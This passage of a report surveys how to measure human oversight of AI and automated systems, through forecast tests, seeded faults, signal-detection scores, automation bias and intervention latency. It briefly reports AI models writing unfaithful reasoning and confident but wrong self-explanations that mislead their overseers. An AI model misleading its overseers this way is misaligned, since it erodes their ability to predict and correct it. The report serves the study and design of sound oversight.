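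Results for question answering are less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of the question. The volunteers were right 61% of the time, but their accuracy varied widely with the type of alteration. When only a quantity changed, for example from "all birds" to "some birds", they were right 82% of the time. When the alteration reversed an assumption, for example by asking about a president of France instead of a king, they were right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A tester could therefore make GPT-4 look predictable or unpredictable by choosing the questions. A fair test would draw its cases from the work the system will actually do, with results reported separately for each type.

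Asking the system to forecast its own performance is not a good substitute. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task. Several leading models of the time became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, when an overseer would most need a warning. Human experts may do better. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as more feasible, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

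A third possibility is to train a separate model as the forecaster. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) proposes this for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because the written reasoning is often not a faithful account of how the model reached its answer and can mislead people who rely on reading it. A good machine forecaster could make an agent more predictable to its overseer, but the forecaster's Brier score does not measure how well the overseer predicts the agent. The overseer's own score improves only if the forecasts arrive before the action and the overseer knows when to distrust them.

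### Situation-awareness probes

Human factors researchers call a person's grasp of the present situation "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed for pilots. As *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes it, the tester freezes a flight simulator at a random moment, blanks all the displays and questions the pilot about the situation. The tester then scores the pilot's answers against the true state of the simulation at that moment.

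*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used this method with people who supervised uncrewed ground vehicles. At each of five freezes, participants answered one question about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection for each vehicle. Each right answer earned one point, for a maximum of 30 per trial. The study reported improvement as a percentage of the first score, so a participant who went from 5 points to 10 would improve by 100%, while one who went from 20 to 25 would improve by only 25%, although both answered five more questions correctly. Comparing the number of extra right answers would be safer.

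The method is easy to apply in the benefits office. The tester could blank the reviewer's screen in the middle of a claim and ask why the claimant missed an appointment (perception), whether the software took that reason into account (comprehension) and whether it will refuse the next claim in the queue (projection). The hurried reviewer, who sees only a recommendation, could answer the question about the appointment only by luck. The projection question is a small forecast test, so anyone who reports predictability and understanding as separate components should count it under only one.

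*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance, which is not close enough for one measure to replace the other. Awareness also varies with workload. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. Testing operators' awareness when workload is low will therefore overstate what they know when they are busy.

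Freezes interrupt the work being measured, and an air traffic controller handling real planes cannot blank the radar. One alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, asks people questions while the task continues, which gives them an extra job to do. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared it with SAGAT. Both methods require someone to know the right answers. This is trivial for a vehicle in a simulator, but if an agent has made 4,000 changes to a company's records overnight, the tester would first have to find out what the agent did.

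### Why self-rated understanding is a weak substitute

Asking people how well they understand is much easier. A widely used questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate ten aspects of a task after they finish. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula as understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention). The score can therefore rise when the task gets easier, even if the person knows no more about the situation. The questionnaire also depends on people noticing what they have missed, a weakness it shares with drivers' ratings of how well they understand an automated car.

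Experiments on explanations show that people can understand a system much less than they feel they do. These experiments rely on the idea that an explanation helps only if people who have read it predict the model's other answers better than people who have not. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they do not, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

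By this standard, the explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment helped very little. The volunteers first predicted GPT-4's answers without an explanation and then with one. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. That is about 14 more right answers in 700, which could be due to chance. Some volunteers switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because they were convinced by a detail in the explanation that had nothing to do with the altered question. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, partly because language models that played the volunteers' role improved much more with them. For the human volunteers, though, a survey question about understanding would have recorded a large improvement even though their predictions hardly improved.

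Better explanations may not be enough to make a system predictable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain themselves and tested whether other models could use the explanations to forecast their behaviour. Explanations written before the training didn't improve the forecasts. After the training, they helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The forecasters were models, so the result doesn't directly apply to people.

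### Whether reviewers notice faulty outputs

A more direct test of understanding is whether people notice when the system gets something wrong. Because real faults may be rare or hard to confirm, testers often introduce faults on purpose, called seeded failures, to see whether the overseer catches them.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in the work of a coding agent. Thirty-six participants each used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a fault that made it fail an automatic check, and in two it contained a silent fault but passed the check. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28% of the silent faults in the first half of the experiment. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed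 51% in the second half.

Participants' confidence did not indicate which faults they had missed. In 79% of the tasks where they handed in code with a silent fault, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The same participant tended to give a higher rating after catching a fault than after missing one, but participants who generally gave high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than others. An office could therefore use such ratings to spot when a reviewer has checked less thoroughly than usual, but not to rank its reviewers.

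Gaze, heart rate and typing rate did not reliably separate caught faults from missed ones either. Participants who caught a fault took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Counting clicks as evidence of oversight would therefore wrongly rate these participants lower.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

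### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine, may explain some of these misses. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. In the study, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They had read that the system was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and 0% for the last ten.

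As the system became less reliable, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. There were only two possible answers, so in the last block they ended up with the system's wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, a common recommendation for preventing automation bias. This did not help, as they were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the advice first. Their first judgements stayed equally accurate throughout, so their final accuracy fell because they changed their answers after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their first judgements fell faster than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues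 cautiously suggest that the physicians wrongly doubted themselves instead of the system. The decline from 90% to 0% was much faster than in most real malfunctions, and a slower one might be even harder to notice. The physicians also had no patient in front of them.

The bias also depends on what the machine recommends. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI grader. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, and the fair mark was either 8 or 2. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' corrected marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 points if it was attributed to an AI. The researchers' regression estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points,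 or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. A benefits office that tested its reviewers only with wrongful approvals might therefore miss a tendency to let wrongful refusals stand.

### Signal detection and d′

The share of faulty outputs a reviewer catches means little without a count of false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which uses both measures, to human oversight. The theory comes from the psychology of perception, where it describes how people pick out faint signals from noise. In oversight, the signal is a faulty output. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion, which together produce their decisions. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is how different faulty and sound outputs look to the reviewer. The criterion is how much evidence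 of a fault the reviewer wants before flagging an output.

The calculation needs the hit rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
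- criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of faulty outputs and flags 10% of sound ones. Then z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. In the basic model, the evidence from faulty and sound outputs forms two bell curves whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart, here about 1.5. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also uses this model to calculate a human's causal share in outcomes.

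Suppose that the reviewer handles 10,000 outputs, 1% of them faulty. The reviewer catches 60 of the 100 faults and also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound outputs. Only 60 of the 1,050 flags, or about 6%, are correct. If 20% of the outputs were faulty, the same level of skill would make 60% of the flags correct. Colleagues who see mostly false flags may start to ignore them, even though the reviewer is equally skilled in both cases.

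The same reviewer could catch more faults by flagging more readily. All three rows of this table have a d′ of about 1.5:

| How readily the reviewer flags | Faults caught, of 100 | Sound outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| Neutrally | 78 | about 2,190 | 3.4% |
| Readily | 90 | 3,960 | 2.2% |

Overall accuracy is almost useless for comparing these policies, because a reviewer who never flags anything judges 99% of outputs correctly, while the reluctant reviewer judges 89.7% correctly.

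The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula. It states how many times likelier the evidence should be for a faulty output than for a sound one before the reviewer flags it:

- threshold = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of faulty outputs) × (benefit of passing a sound output + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of catching a fault + cost of a miss)

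At a fault rate of 1%, the first ratio is 99, so the neutral policy is best if getting a faulty output right matters 99 times as much as getting a sound one right. The reluctant policy would be best if it matters about 45 times as much. The calculation doesn't determine how much worse a wrongful refusal of benefits is than a few minutes of extra checking, but it shows how much worse a reviewer's habits imply it is.

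A reviewer with low sensitivity (d′) needs better evidence, more time or more training, while one with a badly placed criterion needs different instructions or incentives. An evaluator who doesn't separate the two can easily mistake a reviewer's caution for an ability to spot problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised AI agents that used websites full of manipulative design, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for the tricks than people working alone, yet they reported noticing fewer of them. They avoided many of the tricks by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected.

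The software's design can also shift the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two kinds of decision aid can produce equal accuracy while changing how much evidence their users require. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same analysis to language models that act as overseers, whose accuracy can change either because they get better at detecting faults or because they need less evidence to report one.

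### Why a reviewer misses faults

A low d′ doesn't show what caused it, but a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, helps to narrow it down. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they treat monitoring as signal detection and name three preconditions for doing it well. The relevant information has to be available to the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

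The hurried reviewer in the benefits office fails on availability, because the screen does not show the claimant's medical note and even a careful reviewer would miss it. The coding experiment shows the other two failures. Some participants ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence of it on the screen. Gaube and colleagues also warn that explanations do not guarantee understanding, and that people are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods.

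The framework judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching "synergy", where people and AI together do better than either alone. The heart-sound experiment shows how hard synergy is to reach. While the system was 90% accurate, physicians with its advice were right 81% of the time, so the system would have done better without them. Once it began to fail, physicians with its advice did better than the system but worse than they did on their own. A high d′ alone would not establish synergy, because the result also depends on where the reviewer sets the criterion and how good the system is.

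Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. The trials tested whether the template helps people think through a design, but did not measure whether oversight improved.

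### Validating the tests with seeded failures

These tests are all meant to predict how well people will respond when something goes wrong. An organisation can check whether they do by testing its overseers, planting failures in their ordinary work some weeks later without announcing when, and comparing the test scores with how the overseers handled the failures.

The people who score best on forecast tests may not catch the most planted failures. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicting an AI system's behaviour and detecting its errors were distinct tasks. A reviewer may correctly forecast that the software will refuse a claim without realising that the refusal is wrong. Asking reviewers for the probability that the software's recommendation will be correct would bring the test closer to their job. An update to the software can also make last month's forecast scores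 useless.

Testers can check situation-awareness probes by asking the questions shortly before a planted failure. If the probes are valid, people who answer well should catch more failures than people who answer badly. However, the questions themselves can alert people to the failure. An operator who has just had to recall a vehicle's battery level will probably notice when it drops. Testers can detect this effect by leaving the questions out of some runs and comparing the catch rates.

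A d′ from planted faults needs a different check, because it was itself measured with seeded failures. The natural check is to compare it with the reviewer's performance on real faults that a later audit finds. Planted faults can be much easier or harder than real ones. In the coding experiment, the share of silent faults that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A reviewer's d′ therefore depends on the kind of fault as much as on the reviewer.

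Estimates are also imprecise when a test contains few faults. At a fault rate of 1%, a reviewer has to go through about 1,000 outputs to see ten real faults. If the reviewer catches six of them, the true hit rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, that gives a d′ between 0.8 and 2.2. If a reviewer catches every fault in a short test, d′ can't be calculated directly because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a fault to the number caught and one to the total, so that five out of five counts as 92%, and applying the same correction to false alarms. Planting more faults makes the estimates more precise, but reviewers who come to expect a fault in every ten outputs have good reason to flag more readily than they would at one in a hundred. Their hit rate in the test will then overstate their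 hit rate in normal use, even if their d′ is accurate.

Sometimes people don't agree on which outputs are faulty. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the software provider and the employer may disagree about what a fair result is. Without an agreed right answer, researchers can't count hits or false alarms, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias. Planting faults helps only with the kinds that everyone recognises, such as a wrong date of birth, and a reviewer who is excellent at finding those could still be poor at spotting discrimination.

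In other cases the right answer exists, but the overseer lacks the knowledge to find it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), the experts overseeing an AI grader knew their subject but had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know the system's strengths and weaknesses so that they could look where errors were likely. That would help a competent reviewer who is short of time more than one who cannot tell good work from bad even after a long look. If the second reviewer flags 10% of the 10,000 outputs, the flags will cover about 10 of the 100 faults, as many as random picks would.

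## Measuring whether people can intervene in time

A supervisor who spots a fault may still be too late to do anything about it. Intervention latency is the time from the first sign that someone needs to intervene until the intervention takes effect. The time available starts at the same sign and ends once nobody can change the outcome. An intervention succeeds only if the latency is shorter than the time available.

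### The parts of intervention latency

Suppose a warehouse robot leaves its marked lane and heads for an aisle where people are working. A supervisor who is watching several robots on camera stops it after six seconds:

| Part | Ends when | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The supervisor sees that the robot has left its lane | 2.5 |
| Diagnosing | The supervisor realises where it is heading | 1.5 |
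| Deciding | The supervisor chooses to stop it instead of steering it back | 0.5 |
| Acting | The supervisor presses the stop button | 0.5 |
| Stopping | The robot comes to rest | 1.0 |

An alarm would mainly reduce the time the supervisor takes to notice a problem, and better brakes would reduce only the time the robot takes to stop. The parts can overlap, because the supervisor may reach for the button while still working out where the robot is going. A tester should therefore time the total latency directly, as well as each part.

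Most of the evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over, and most of those studies stop timing before the car responds to the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually take this to be a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

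An intervention can take time to resolve a danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of ordinary drives with assistance systems that the driver has to supervise. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five, measured by how soon it would hit the other vehicle at their current speeds. Wang and Zhou estimate that the median conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve after the switch-off. Drivers who braked or steered typically began less than a tenth of a second before the switch-off, so measuring only up to their first input would leave out nearly all of the time needed to resolve the conflict.

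Researchers also have to define when it is too late to intervene. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how long a drifting car would take to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. A car needs time to turn, so a driver who takes over just before that moment is too late. They therefore counted a takeover as a failure if less than half a second remained. This cut-off is a judgement, since one driver took over with 0.46 seconds remaining and stayed on the road, while another took over with 0.9 seconds remaining and went off it. The researchers warn that a different cut-off would change their results.

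### The probability of timely intervention

Both durations vary from one occasion to the next, so the measure is a probability:

- probability of timely intervention = P(latency < time available)

Response times usually cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slow responses. The lognormal distribution has this shape, and the logarithms of lognormal times follow a bell curve. Suppose a supervisor's response times are lognormal with a median of 6 seconds, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. If 10 seconds are available, the limit is (ln 10 − ln 6) ÷ 0.5, or about 1.02, standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. About 85% of response times fall below that limit, so the supervisor has about an 85% chance of intervening in time. If only 5 seconds are available, the limit is about 0.36 standard deviations below the middle, and the chance falls to about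 36%.

Someone who knew only the median might think that 10 seconds was a comfortable allowance for a 6-second response. In fact, the supervisor would need 13.7 seconds to succeed 95% of the time and 19.2 seconds to succeed 99% of the time. The median also hides differences between supervisors. All three in this table have a median of 6 seconds:

| Supervisor | Standard deviation of log latency | In time with 5 seconds | In time with 10 seconds |
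|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2 | 18% | 99% |
| Average | 0.5 | 36% | 85% |
| Erratic | 1.0 | 43% | 70% |

The steady supervisor is the best choice when there are 10 seconds to intervene but the worst when there are only 5, because an erratic supervisor sometimes reacts fast enough.

Uncertainty about the time available also affects the probability of intervening in time. If the time available is also lognormal, with a median of 10 seconds and the same spread as the average supervisor's latency, and the two vary independently, the probability falls from 85% to 76%. The calculation must also include people who never respond, whose latency is effectively infinite. If the average supervisor misses the problem in 15% of cases and responds as described in the rest, the probability with exactly 10 seconds available is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.

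Nuclear safety analysts already make this comparison. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA) (NUREG-2256)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a method, developed at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for estimating how often people fail at critical tasks. According to NRC slides, the method calculates the probability of running out of time by comparing the distributions of the time required and the time available. It calculates the probability of a mental error separately. Analysts have often used a single figure for the time required, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, but *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that this can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions.

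### How quickly drivers respond to a warning

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Drivers in these studies took over after a warning, a critical event on the road, or both at once. The average of the 520 mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

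To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues compared groups within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with both hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Getting a warning instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning | 1.41 seconds faster |
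| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |

The figure for sound and vibration rests on five or fewer studies of each. The handheld device probably matters so much because the driver has to put it down. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the warning.

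Drivers who have more time use more of it, for instance to check their mirrors. Latency therefore depends on the time available, and testers cannot use latencies measured with 30 seconds available to predict what would happen with five. They have to measure latency in situations about as urgent as the real ones.

Using these averages would also overstate the probability of timely intervention, because they leave out drivers who did not react at all. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, from which they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. In contrast, drivers who were in no hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in an experiment that Wang and Zhou cite.

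Studies that tested different warning times have recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. In the studies where they could calculate the difference, the recommended time exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself. They propose that cars should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer, but warn that drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

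Real warnings can come far later than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The cars issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lanes. Both intervals are shorter than the fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies, so a driver who relied on these warnings would almost never have been in time.

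### How quickly drivers respond to a silent failure

In a silent failure, the system goes wrong without warning, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. People also react more slowly when supervising automation than when driving. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites an experiment in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane. Drivers supervising the automation took 1.27 seconds to start steering, compared with 0.69 seconds for those already steering.

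*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator where the car failed to recognise hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible 8 to 15 seconds ahead. Drivers never took over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, and the average lead time was 1.1 seconds. They did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

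The measured latency also depends on when the clock starts. Starting it when the parked vehicle came into view, rather than when the pedestrian appeared, would add several seconds. Wang, He and colleagues counted any takeover before the collision as a success, and the simulator then skipped the rest of the event. Some of the late takeovers might have ended in a crash on a real road, so the success rate of about 85% is probably too high.

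Mole and colleagues used their own simulator experiment to estimate how likely drivers are to take over in time. Volunteers supervised a car on a bend and took over when it began to drift. If the drift would take the car out of its lane in 2 seconds, a model based on their responses predicts that drivers would be too late 1.3% of the time. This rises to 4.4% if they also have to listen for particular letters in a spoken sequence.

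Mole and colleagues call these predictions a best case, because the volunteers expected failures and had no traffic to deal with. Adding one second to every response, roughly the difference between a first and a second takeover, raises the predicted failure rate above 75% for a car that stops turning on a typical British motorway bend or country road. The motorway bend leaves only 2.7 seconds, and in the model the average driver takes over with about 1.3 seconds left. The car needs half a second of that to turn, so a one-second delay would leave too little time.

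The same person's responses also varied a lot. Differences among each driver's own responses accounted for about 61% of the variation in the model's predictions, and differences between drivers for about 35%. One test of a supervisor is therefore a poor predictor of how quickly that person will respond the next time.

### Software agents

A software agent can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone reads its log. Suppose an agent in the benefits office decides a claim every 20 seconds, and a faulty update makes it start refusing valid claims. A supervisor reads the log once an hour and needs another six minutes to find the problem and shut the agent down. The fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the hour, so the latency ranges from 6 to 66 minutes and averages 36. The agent decides an average of 108 claims in that time.

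Whether that matters depends on when the decisions take effect. Suppose each letter goes out 30 minutes after the decision, and shutting down the agent also holds back the letters still waiting. The supervisor can stop the first wrong letter only if the fault began less than 24 minutes before a log reading, which has a probability of 40%. On average, though, only about 32 of the 108 letters have gone out when the agent stops. The probability of stopping the first wrong letter would be a suitable measure for an action that must never happen, such as deleting the only copy of a file. For refusal letters, the share that the supervisor stops is more informative.

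Noticing the problem takes 30 of the 36 minutes. Reading the log more often would shorten that time, as would an automatic alarm when the refusal rate jumps. A faster stop button would save very little time.

### Reversible actions and deliberate pauses

The time available can extend past the moment an action takes effect, if the action can be undone. If the office keeps deleted files for 30 days, a supervisor has up to 30 days to restore one, but nobody can undo a leak of confidential data once a stranger has read it. The time it takes to restore a file is part of the latency, just like the time a robot takes to stop.

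Whether an action can be undone depends on which outcome matters. The benefits office can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay the arrears weeks later, but to protect the claimant's home, it would have to act before any eviction. Undoing an action also gets harder as an agent builds on it. A wrong address is easy to correct at first, but harder once the agent has used it for a month of letters and copied it into three other databases.

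An organisation can also extend the time available by adding a pause before an action takes effect. If the benefits office held every letter for 66 minutes, the supervisor would always read the log in time to stop the first wrong one, but might not notice the fault. If the supervisor overlooks it in 40% of readings, the probability of success is 60%. Holding letters for 126 minutes allows a second reading and raises the probability to 84%, assuming the two readings are independent. They may not be, because someone who has misunderstood a log once may well misunderstand it again.

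The pause protects nobody while the supervisor is away or cut off from the system, unless the letter cannot go out without approval. In that case, the pause turns the supervisor from what Baum and Laux call a "switch" into a "gate".

Pausing an agent can do harm, since an emergency payment that arrives two hours late may be useless. So it makes sense to let the agent take easily reversible actions at once and pause only before the others. Someone then has to sort the actions correctly, because an action wrongly labeled as easy to reverse will go ahead without a pause for anyone to intervene.

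A car on a motorway cannot simply pause, but it can slow down to give the driver more time. At 100 kilometres an hour, it reaches an obstacle 100 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds, and at half that speed it takes 7.2 seconds. But drivers may use part of the extra time by responding later. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond for each additional second available, so their safety margin grew by only about 0.36 seconds.

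### Unannounced drills

Seeded failures can validate this measure too, if the organisation first predicts how often its supervisors will intervene in time. These drills have to come without notice, because predictable ones, such as a drill every Monday morning, would make supervisors look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the warning, in addition to the one second they gained from having taken over before.

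In the benefits office, the tester could make a test copy of the agent refuse invented but valid claims on a randomly chosen day, then record when the supervisor opens the log, reports the fault and shuts the agent down. These records would show how long each step took. The tester could also use them in place of the supervisor's own impression of being in control, which can mislead. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a steering experiment in which slower reactions were associated with higher ratings of "sufficient control".

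The tester must keep the drills in which nobody responded, because dropping them would make people look faster than they are. If a drill ends after an hour without a response, the latency is unknown but longer than an hour. Mole and colleagues handled trials that ended before the driver took over in the same way.

The tester can check the earlier lognormal prediction by varying the time available. If supervisors intervene in time in about 85% of drills with 10 seconds and 36% with 5, the model is probably sound over that range. This takes many drills, because even if supervisors intervene in time in 17 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 64% and 95%. Repeating the drill with the same few people produces more data but removes the surprise, so the tester should spread the drills over many supervisors and shifts. One or two drills per person are too few to rank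 individuals, so the result will describe only the office as a whole.

Drills with dangerous machinery need a simulator or a second person who can step in. Both make the test less realistic, because people may respond differently when they know or suspect that nobody can get hurt.

### Fast responses that are wrong

A fast reaction can be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload sometimes responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7. Choosing the notice period by reaction time alone would therefore favor 3 seconds over the safer 7.

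A response can also be too weak. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, each volunteer drove with and without the task of listening for letters. When they took over with the same time left, they turned the wheel about 12% less if they were listening. A measure based only on when they took over would have missed this.

Evaluators should report the probability of timely intervention together with the share of timely interventions that were right. If a supervisor intervenes in time in 85% of cases and does the right thing in 90% of those, the overall success rate is about 77%. Both figures have to come from the same drills, because people who hurry to meet a deadline may make more mistakes.

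Drills should also include cases in which the supervisor ought to do nothing, so that false alarms show up. Stopping an agent can itself do damage. For example, if the agent in the benefits office is stopped halfway through moving claimants' records to a new database, some records may end up in neither the old database nor the new one. The right intervention might then be to let the agent finish the transfer and stop it before the next one, even though this takes longer.

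## Measuring authority and the options left to the human

A supervisor who knows the right moment to stop an agent also needs the authority to stop it. Authority is the right and the practical power to change what the system does. In practice, people use the word for at least four things, which the benefits office can illustrate:

- A formal right to refuse: the rules say that no refusal stands unless the reviewer agrees.
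- A working technical means: when the reviewer clicks "reject", the refusal letter does not go out.
- A useful set of alternatives: the reviewer can approve the claim, ask for a doctor's note or pass the case to a specialist, instead of having to choose between refusing it and leaving it unpaid in a queue.
- Freedom from penalties: rejecting the software's recommendation does not cost the reviewer a bonus, a promotion or an evening of paperwork.

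An office can easily provide some of these without the others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or intervening in a workplace that ignores an overseer's actions by default. An option can also be real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. An engineer can find a broken button by testing it, but to find out whether the consequences of pressing a working one are too serious, someone has to look at what happens to the people who press it.

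### The responsibility-authority double bind

People who must answer for an outcome they lack the authority to change are in a double bind. In 1993, Larry Hirschhorn described a nuclear power plant whose managers required staff to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Staff were at fault if they departed from a procedure, and also if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. Regulators could fine licensed operators personally for errors. The staff coped by quietly working around the rules, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

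Software that gives advice can put people in the same position. The benefits reviewer is blamed for rejecting a correct recommendation, and also for accepting a wrong one, because the reviewer signed the letter. In both cases, the software has effectively made the decision if the reviewer has no time or evidence to reach an independent one. Critics call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

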